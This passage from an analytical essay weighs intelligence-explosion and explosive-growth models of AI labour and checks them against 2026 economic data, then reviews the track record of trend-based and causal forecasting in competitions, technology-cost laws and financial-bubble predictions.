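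Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the survey that estimated r for computer chess, expects a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he had doubted a software-only explosion because, he argued, research depends on computing power for experiments as well as on thinking.

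The AI Futures Project and Erdil therefore disagree mainly about how much research labour speeds up research progress. Both can accept that AI now does a great deal of useful work inside these companies. The AI Futures Project expects more of that work to keep speeding up progress, while Erdil expects a shortage of experiments to hold progress back.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a position between them. He thinks the evidence greatly strengthens the case that better AI adds research labour, but only slightly strengthens the case that more labour increases total research effort. A doubling of pace without faster growth in computing power counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps. It doesn't test the view that computing power caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR saw no serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but Anthropic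 redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion "could still go either way".

The present speed-up is compatible with either a low ceiling or no ceiling. Under the cube-root rule, a 1.7-fold speed-up requires 4.9 times the research labour, close to the figure in Anthropic's survey. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5 and a ceiling of 2, the same speed-up requires 5.7 times the labour. Doubling the labour from these levels would raise the speed-up to 2.1 in the first case and 1.8 in the second, a difference too small to detect given METR's margins of error. Multiplying the labour by sixteen instead would raise the speed-up to 4.3 in the first case and just under 2 in the second.

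## Whether AI labour would restore the feedback in the whole economy

A shortage of chips can hold back research at one AI company, but the economy as a whole can respond by building more of them. In Kremer's model, higher output led to more people, and more people had more ideas. Falling birth rates broke the link between output and population, but AI labour might restore the feedback. If machines can do people's work, higher output can pay for more labour in the form of chips, data centres and robots, and some of that labour can go into research.

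### Labour that output can buy

Economists call an input accumulable if spending more output on it increases its supply. Machines are accumulable, but human labour no longer is. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, worked out what would happen if AI made labour accumulable. In their model, output is

Y = A × K^m

where A is technology and K is the stock of machines, including those that do the work of people. The exponent m is 1 if twice as many machines produce twice as much, and lower if land or energy runs short. Technology follows Jones's idea production function, with research paid for out of output, so doubling research effort eventually multiplies technology by 2^r.

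If doubling machines multiplies output by 2^m and doubling research effort multiplies it by 2^r, doubling both multiplies it by 2^(m+r). When m + r is above 1, output more than doubles, the economy can more than double its inputs in the next round, and growth is hyperbolic. Based on Bloom and colleagues' figures for the American economy, r is about 0.32, so hyperbolic growth requires m to be above 0.68. With m at 0.9, doubling the inputs multiplies output by 2.3. If people kept their present work, m would be nearer 0.35, roughly capital's share of income, and output would rise only 1.6-fold. Growth would then fade unless the population grew.

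The acceleration is gentle at first. With m and ψ both equal to 1, the equations give a feedback exponent of about 0.24, less than half of Roodman's estimate for world history. On such a curve, the time to the singularity date depends on how fast the economy is already growing when machines take over the work. It would be about 140 years at 3% annual growth and about 14 years at 30%.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that speed with a second model, which has no technological progress. Growth in this model settles at a constant rate, which can be very high if AI workers are cheap. They used 2023 chip prices and an estimate of the brain's computing power to put the cost of one worker's worth of AI, excluding robots, at about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invests 20% of its output grows by more than 30% a year. With a higher estimate of the brain's computing power, the cost is $150,000,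 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced to grow that fast.

Tom Davidson made a similar argument in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. Erdil and Besiroglu say he gave a 30% probability to growth above 30% a year this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives, while they put the odds at about even.

Epoch AI built a more detailed model, *GATE* (2025), in which investment in chips and software gradually automates more tasks. In the model, AI adds workers but does not speed up research outside AI, so growth rises and then levels off. Epoch AI left out the effect on other research partly because it would often have made growth hyperbolic, and infinite consumption is hard to handle when solving for the best investment plan. GATE therefore lacks a singularity by assumption. With its default settings, growth reaches 23% in 2027, which Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth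 redux* calls extremely unlikely. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges another unrealistic assumption, that AI can do every task without extra equipment such as robots.

### When an essential task stays with people

According to Jones and Tonetti's summary in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones found in 2017 that growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, but that bottlenecks may limit it if automation is only partial.

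Suppose output depends on two tasks according to

Y = 1 / (1/a + 1/b)

where a and b are the amounts of each task. This formula has an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If a and b are both 2, output is 1. If machines then make a infinite while people go on doing b, output rises to 2, and after that it can grow only as fast as b.

Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links. They consider a case where AI does unlimited amounts of the work that makes up a third of the economy, roughly the part that cognitive workers do now. Output would rise by 50% with an elasticity of 0.5, but by only 18% with 0.3, the value they prefer.

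Those figures exclude displaced workers from the remaining tasks, but Erdil and Besiroglu's formula includes them. If these workers were equally good at their new work, the remaining tasks would have 50% more labour and equipment, and output would rise by nearly 80% instead of 18%. The formula also shows how a one-time gain could look like explosive growth. If people kept a tenth of all tasks and the elasticity were 0.5, output could rise a hundredfold. That would be growth of 31% a year if spread over 17 years, but less than 10% a year if spread over 50.

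To see how fast automation might spread, Jones and Tonetti simulated an economy in which it affects both production and research. They based the simulation on American history since 1950 and asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, a method they call a "heroic measurement". In the version that extends the past trend in private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In the version where the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always requires people.

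They summarise the strength of the feedback in one number, Φ. It combines r with how much new ideas improve machines and labour, and with how much better machines add to output. In the case where people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth explodes if Φ is above 1. If Φ is below 1, growth per person settles at

Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. The computer version has a Φ of about 2. The private-business version has a Φ of 0.95, which with population growth of 1% a year gives eventual growth of 19%. At 0.9 it would be 9%, and with a constant population it would be zero. So when Φ is below 1, AI makes the economy much more responsive to population growth but does not replace it.

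RAND compared AI that can replace workers completely with AI that only assists them. In its simulations, full replacement added an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth (median 2.6).

### Objections and replies

Some tasks may resist automation for a long time. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) finds that physical work is a more lasting obstacle. If computing power were unlimited, people would keep their place in the economy only if some essential physical task remained impossible for machines at any cost.

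One reply is that scarcity attracts investment. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve with data. In the model, when tasks can't easily replace one another, capital flows towards the tasks with the least data, and automation eventually becomes complete. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the last tasks are the most valuable to automate, because automating each one removes a remaining bottleneck. If machines took over the same number of tasks every year, growth would be slow at first and extremely fast as the last tasks were automated.

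Jones and Tonetti's simulations show the same late acceleration, so the dispute is largely about when, if ever, the last tasks will be automated. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a newer model by Davidson and colleagues in which bottlenecks do not prevent a singularity if automation spreads fast enough. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also attributes most of the disagreement to weak links. Nobody has measured how hard the last tasks are, and past automation has mostly covered the easier ones.

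Building also takes time. In GATE, adding an amount I to a capital stock K costs I + a × I² / (2K), so equipment costs more the faster the economy adds it. If a is five years, expanding the stock by 3% in a year costs 7.5% extra, and expanding it by 30% costs 75% extra. This makes rapid growth expensive but doesn't cap it. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached 15%, so 30% would only double the record. The comparison is somewhat generous because China could copy methods and buy machines from richer countries, which the world as a whole can't do.

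Physical limits would eventually end the acceleration, but perhaps not soon. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that people use about a thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight, and have built on about 1.5% of the habitable land. Output could therefore grow about a hundredfold without any gain in efficiency, which would take less than 18 years at 30% a year. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, argues that efficiency can also improve enormously. Energy use per calculation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, a 1940s computer. Computing is an unusually favourable example, though, and similar savings are unlikely in smelting steel or moving freight.

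Governments could also restrict AI. Large training runs need conspicuous amounts of hardware, which makes them easier to police, but they become cheaper as software improves. Erdil and Besiroglu expect something like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They also cite England's bans on machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers, which smugglers evaded from the 1780s and Parliament had repealed by the 1840s. This is good evidence that one country can't keep a valuable technology to itself, but weaker evidence about rules that keep people in particular jobs, such as requiring human supervision in hospitals and courts. Such a rule would create a weak link even where AI could do the work.

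### Nordhaus's tests

Most of these models describe what would follow if AI could replace labour, but not how to tell that the change had begun. William Nordhaus made the most direct attempt to turn the claim into one economists could test.

In Nordhaus's model, computers and other information capital improve rapidly while labour does not. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, producers rely increasingly on information capital, capital's share of income approaches 100%, and growth speeds up. With an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year, growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. The growth rate itself eventually grows exponentially, as in a double exponential, so output stays finite at every date. Nordhaus counted growth above 20% a year as a singularity, which his simulated economy reached when capital's share passed about 80%.

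He derived six tests from the model and applied them to American data up to about 2015. Two were weakly positive, but capital's share was rising so slowly that it would not reach 80% until around 2100. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updated the exercise in July 2026, keeping three of the tests and adding new indicators. The table combines its results with later figures on productivity from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026) and on labour's share of income from the International Business Times (December 2026).

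| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's verdict | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital readily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous | Dropped by Stanford, for lack of timely estimates |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative | Output per hour up 2.1% in a year, with no break from recent growth |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive, but about a century away | Pay and benefits down to 49.6% of gross domestic income |
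| The ratio of capital to output rises faster and faster | Negative | Dropped by Stanford, because the ratio could move either way |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Positive, but over a century away | Software and research still gaining share |
| Official figures miss rapid productivity growth | Negative | Dropped by Stanford, for lack of regular estimates |

### What the 2026 figures can show

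Productivity growth of 2.1% is at the low end of its range over the past two years, and it is a poor measure of AI's contribution. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found that AI's effect on national productivity appeared small so far and that the recent pickup probably had causes that predate generative AI.

If pay and benefits stay near their third-quarter level, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half of national income. The other 50.4% isn't directly comparable with Nordhaus's 80%, because it includes production taxes, depreciation and the earnings of the self-employed as well as the return on machines. Jones and Tonetti's series is closer to his measure, and has capital's share rising from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. At that pace it would reach 80% in about 2120. Most of the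 rise came before generative AI, and Nordhaus noted that some economists attributed much of the earlier increase to housing or mismeasurement.

Growth may accelerate without a rising capital share. Automation raises the share by giving machines more tasks, but cheaper machine work lowers it when tasks can't easily replace one another. In Jones and Tonetti's central case, the two effects roughly cancel, and growth accelerates while capital's share stays near 37%. A forecaster relying on Nordhaus's test for a rising share would miss this acceleration.

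Spending on AI shows one link of the feedback more clearly. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts investment in data centres and their equipment at about 2.5% of American GDP. Using the Federal Reserve's economic model, he estimates that the buildout has raised GDP by only 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. The effect is small mainly because the United States imports about three-quarters of the extra investment. A feedback in the world economy would also include chips made abroad.

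Output is therefore being spent on machines on a large scale. Furman's simulation leaves out any gain in productivity, so it doesn't show whether the machines are adding labour and thereby raising output. He thinks such gains have begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large". The 0.3% measures the demand created by construction and equipment orders, and building warehouses that stayed empty would also create such demand.

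Stanford's tracker includes a more direct check, an estimate of how much of each dollar spent on electronics goes to capital rather than labour along the whole supply chain. That share would reach 100% if machines could make more machines without people, but it has been flat or slightly falling. Of the tracker's 12 indicators, two gave strong evidence of transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both continued trends from before 2019, which the scoring method deliberately counts as evidence.

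Economic growth has not accelerated in 2026, which counts against the most aggressive forecasts, such as GATE's default of 23% growth in 2027. Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry version, in which growth exceeds 6% by 2030, can also be tested soon. The slower forecasts are much harder to tell apart. In the version based on private business, the economy follows almost the same path for the next 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep 3% of them forever.

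## How forecasts from shape and from causes have scored

It would take 75 years to learn which model of the AI economy is right, but researchers in other fields have scored large numbers of forecasts. Their results give some idea of whether knowing the cause of a trend makes a forecast more accurate.

### Lucas's argument

The best-known argument that it should comes from the economist Robert Lucas. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), he pointed out that the relations economists fit to data come from people's decisions, which depend on their expectations. When a government changes its policy, people revise those expectations and the fitted relation changes too.

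One of his examples was the Phillips curve, which links higher inflation to lower unemployment and higher output. In Lucas's version, producers see the price of their own product immediately but learn only later how prices in general have changed. When all prices rise unexpectedly, each producer partly mistakes the rise for stronger demand and produces more. Suppose inflation is usually 2% and each extra point of it raises output by half a percent. Years with 4% inflation then have output 1% above normal, and a curve fitted to those years implies that permanent inflation of 4% would keep output there. But once people expect 4%, producers no longer mistake it for stronger demand, and output returns to normal. More data from the period when inflation was usually 2% would not reveal the problem.

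Lucas accepted that economists' models forecast well a few quarters ahead. Forecasters kept them accurate by refitting them often, ignoring pre-1947 data, and adjusting the equations for recent errors. Those habits make sense if the underlying relations drift. With enough drift, a model that predicts the next quarter accurately can still be useless for the long run, so Lucas denied that short-term success was evidence of long-term reliability.

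Later studies partly support Lucas. Alogoskoufis and Smith, in *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, used British data starting in 1857 and American data starting in 1892. They found large shifts in how wages responded around 1914 and in the late 1960s, when the monetary systems that had restrained inflation broke down. But Blanchard, in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, found that the October 1979 change in monetary policy had little direct effect on the American Phillips curve, at least until 1982. Lucas's theory, like the birth rates of 1960, gave a reason to expect a break but not its date.

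### Forecasting competitions

Since 1982, the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues have run competitions in which entrants receive the first part of many data series and forecast the rest. The fourth compared 61 methods on 100,000 series (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M4 Competition*). One benchmark averaged the forecasts from three kinds of exponential smoothing, a simple technique that gives recent values the most weight.

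All six entries that used only machine learning did worse than this benchmark, according to SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020). The University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions* reports that only one of the six beat a still simpler method, which repeats the last value after adjusting for the season. But the winning entry, which combined exponential smoothing with a neural network, had an error about 10% lower than the benchmark's.

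Both the simple and the elaborate methods behind these results extrapolated from shape, though the results are often cited in favour of simple extrapolation. The second competition came closer to testing knowledge of causes. It used far fewer series and gave forecasters much more information about each (R-bloggers, *M4 Forecasting Competition*, 2017). Forecasters could also question the companies that had supplied the data. The organisers found that the extra information made little or no difference to accuracy.

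The fifth competition, in 2020, asked entrants to forecast sales at Walmart and gave them prices and other explanatory data. Machine-learning entries that could use these data clearly beat the simple benchmarks, but they only had to forecast 28 days ahead.

### When a trend contradicts its causes

Armstrong and Collopy (1993), in *Causal Forces*, tested a simple way of adding causal knowledge to extrapolation. They recorded only which way the causes of a series pushed it, without modelling the causes themselves. "Growth" forces push a series up whatever its recent trend, and "decay" forces push it down. "Supporting" forces reinforce the current trend, "opposing" forces resist it, and "regressing" forces pull the series back towards an average. A company's inventory, for example, faces opposing forces, because a large inventory is expensive to hold and a small one can leave customers without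 goods.

Armstrong and Collopy labelled the series themselves using only general knowledge, and could label 104 of 126 yearly economic and demographic series from the first Makridakis competition. A set of rules then combined four extrapolation methods, giving the trend less weight when it contradicted the label. The labels reduced the median error from 2.98% to 2.85% one year ahead, and from 14.3% to 12.5% six years ahead. All of the six-year gain came from series whose causes were clear, and the labels made six-year forecasts slightly worse for series whose causes were unclear.

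They also tried a simpler rule of forecasting no change whenever a series' trend contradicted the causes. The table gives median errors for these series. The longer forecasts are for six years ahead, or 18 quarters for the navy data.

| Data | One period ahead, trend extended | One period ahead, trend ignored | Longer forecast, trend extended | Longer forecast, trend ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
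| First competition (20 series) | 8.3% | 6.8% | 19.9% | 11.9% |
| Product sales | 9.3% | 7.6% | 28.1% | 18.0% |
| Other economic and demographic data | 5.5% | 4.4% | 35.6% | 16.2% |
| US Navy personnel | 4.0% | 3.2% | 20.1% | 12.8% |
| Chinese epidemics | 27.7% | 25.0% | 133% | 71.8% |

The last two rows are weaker evidence for causal knowledge than they look. Armstrong and Collopy had little information about the navy's numbers and treated every trend in them as contrary, so that row shows only that extending trends worked badly there. In the epidemics, they took a falling rate of increase as the sign that the causes had turned, but that is a feature of the curve's shape. The choice of error measure also matters. Measured by the average ratio of errors, extending the trend in the first competition's 20 series was 30% worse than ignoring it one year ahead, but 10% better six years ahead.

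When a trend agreed with its labelled causes, extending it roughly halved the error compared with forecasting no change. Only about a fifth of trends in the three economic data sets contradicted their causes, so the blunt rule would reduce error across all such series by less than 4% one year ahead and almost 9% six years ahead.

Later work suggests that the gains depend on circumstances. *Rule-Based Forecasting* (Armstrong, Adya and Collopy) reports that its rules cut errors by a third compared with a plain average of methods when the trend is strong, the forecast covers a long period and the forecaster knows the subject well. Without such conditions, the rules neither helped nor hurt. *Decomposition by Causal Forces* (Armstrong, 2005) split series into parts that different causes pushed in different directions, and forecast each part separately. This more than halved the error for nine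 suitable series and made little difference for three others.

### Forecasting the cost of technology

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) ran a larger test in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, using 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They repeatedly chose a past date, fitted six proposed laws to the data from before it, and compared the forecasts with what happened next.

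One law was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time total past production doubles. Wright's law at least points to a cause, because producers learn by making things, whereas Moore's law uses only the date. Wright's law did best, by a small margin. A law that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size.

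Moore's law and Wright's law performed so similarly because production of most technologies grew roughly exponentially. If total past production doubles every three years and each doubling reduces cost by 20%, cost falls by about 7% a year under either law. The forecasts diverge if production stops growing. If yearly output then stays constant for 15 years, Moore's law predicts a 67% fall in cost over that period and Wright's law a 36% fall. The database contained few technologies whose production had dropped significantly, so the test could hardly show whether knowing the cause of falling costs improves forecasts when that cause weakens.

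Forecast errors grew quickly as forecasts looked further ahead. Nagy and colleagues measured each error as the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and actual cost, and found that the square root of the error typically rose by 0.025 for each additional year ahead. With logarithms to base 10, a method that is off by 10% after one year would be off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and 2.9 after twenty. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11.

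Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived the growth of the error from a model in which cost follows a steady trend with random shocks. If successive shocks are unrelated, the squared error is proportional to

h + h²/m

where h is the number of years ahead and m the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from misjudging the trend, and it dominates once the forecast looks further ahead than the data reach back. With five yearly changes, the typical error ten years ahead is five times the error one year ahead. Hindcasts for 53 technologies matched the predicted spread of errors well, so even a forecaster who ignores causes can estimate how wrong a cost forecast is likely to be. The calculation assumes that the trend itself does not change.

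### Bubble forecasts published in advance

Cost laws describe steady exponential change. The most systematic published forecasts for faster-than-exponential curves concern financial bubbles. The physicist Didier Sornette and his colleagues think bubbles grow because traders imitate one another. As imitation strengthens, traders become more likely to sell all at once, which would cause a crash. Investors will hold the asset only if its price rises fast enough to compensate for that risk. If a crash would take 20% off the price and has a 5% chance of happening this month, the price must rise by about 1%, or by 5% if the chance is 25%.

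*Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (2010) sets out the derivation. Under further assumptions about how traders influence one another, the price before a crash follows

log(price) = a − b × (T − t)^m

where m is between 0 and 1. The price stays finite at the singularity date T, but its growth rate goes to infinity. With m at one third, the growth rate quadruples as the remaining time falls from eight months to one. Sornette's full equation adds oscillations that become faster as T approaches, for a total of seven adjustable numbers. He treats T as the most likely end of the bubble, whether the price then crashes or merely levels off.

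Sornette's group at ETH Zurich began testing the model publicly in November 2009. The group wrote down its forecasts but at first published only a digital fingerprint of each document (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2009, *The Financial Bubble Experiment*). It released the documents about six months later, so that it could not alter a forecast or hide a failure. Few of the forecasters discussed so far faced such a strict check.

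Scoring was less strict, because the group had not defined success beforehand. Of the first four forecasts, it counted those for gold and Brazilian shares as successes. Gold fell 13% within the forecast period. Brazilian shares fell 11% about two weeks after the widest forecast window closed, but the group counted the forecast as a success because growth had stalled inside the window. The other two forecasts were for a European bond index, which had already slowed before the forecast, and cotton, which fell 12% and then recovered.

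A larger round in November 2010 gave forecast dates for 25 assets. Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010), in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, later gave at least 15 of those dates their top score and at least three the bottom score, on a scale they called somewhat subjective. But at least 20 of the assets had a major correction within three days of the last data used, so the 15 successes amount to far fewer than 15 independent pieces of evidence. For 23 of the assets, the wider forecast window had opened by the day of the last data, so many of the forecasts amounted to a claim that the bubble might already be ending. The published scores include no comparison with assets the method had not selected, and without one we can't judge whether the method beat chance.

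### Why the end date is hard to estimate

Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, found that T is among the parameters the data determine least well. Changing it barely affects the fit if the oscillations are adjusted slightly. They generated 1,000 artificial price histories from Sornette's own equation, adding noise like that before Hong Kong's 1987 crash. The average estimate of T was accurate from about 60 trading days before the end, but individual estimates had a standard deviation of about half the time remaining. With 60 days left, a 95% range would therefore run from the present to 120 days ahead. Real forecasters have only one history and can't be sure that the equation is right. Brée and colleagues concluded that the windows in recent forecasts were probably too narrow.

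Other critics questioned the proposed cause. If a crash is always possible, investors must always expect the price to rise, but *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* reports that the curve sometimes falls in 18 of 30 published fits. Of the 11 crashes it identified in Hong Kong between 1970 and 2008, seven had fits that met Sornette's criteria for a bubble. However, it found that the model could have predicted the fall that began in 2007. In *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?*, Laloux, Potters and colleagues saw no convincing theory behind the method, although they disclosed their own forecast of a fall in Japanese government bonds in May 1995.

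Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2011) replied in *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model* that many critics had misunderstood a fast-changing method, and they set out what they considered best practice. That is a fair answer to someone who tested an outdated version, but a method that keeps changing is slow to build up a track record. The forecasts also used only prices. Nobody measured how much traders were imitating one another, so the forecasts were based on shape, although imitation was a plausible cause.

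### The same curve for population and the economy

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, applied the approach to centuries of data instead of months. They fitted curves to world population, world output and share prices, and put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. They drew their theory from Kremer's model and from a version in which technology and capital can grow explosively together even if population is constant.

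They knew that population growth had peaked around 1970. They argued that friction and the finite size of a system always round off a singularity in physics, and that the slowdown could therefore mean humanity was already entering the transition to a new regime. This makes the theory hard to test, because both continued acceleration and its end would count as support.

Extended to 2026, the two main curves fitted to population give roughly 12 and 14 billion people, compared with an actual 8.3 billion. Holding growth at its 1990s rate would have given about 8.8 billion.

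Their curve for American share prices put the Dow Jones index at 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and at 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and ended 2025 at about 48,000. If it had grown from 11,000 in early 2000 at its average twentieth-century rate of about 5.3% a year, it would have reached roughly 42,000 by then. Neither constant-growth forecast uses knowledge of causes. As with Kurzweil's forecasts for computing, much of the error came from assuming that growth would keep accelerating.

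### From short forecasts to long ones

The success of simple extrapolation in competitions is weak support for a long hyperbolic forecast. Even for yearly data, the first competition's forecasts went only six years ahead. Over longer periods, an error in the estimated growth rate distorts a hyperbolic forecast far more than an exponential one. Suppose growth is really 1.8% a year but a forecaster estimates 2%. With B = 1, the forecast puts the singularity 50 years away instead of 55. The table shows how far the forecast would exceed the true value.

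| Years ahead | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 4% | 6% |
| 40 | 8% | 36% |
| 45 | 9% | 82% |

After five years, the hyperbolic forecast looks as good as the exponential one. A forecaster who tested both over only five years would not see how differently they behave later.

The evidence that causal knowledge helps has a similar limit. In Armstrong and Collopy's study, causal labels helped more at six years than at one, but nobody tested them at fifty. None of the 79 series with clear causes had supporting forces, the category closest to a feedback loop. The labels also gave only a direction. The label for world population in 1960 would presumably have been "growth", which was correct but would not have shown that the growth rate was about to peak.
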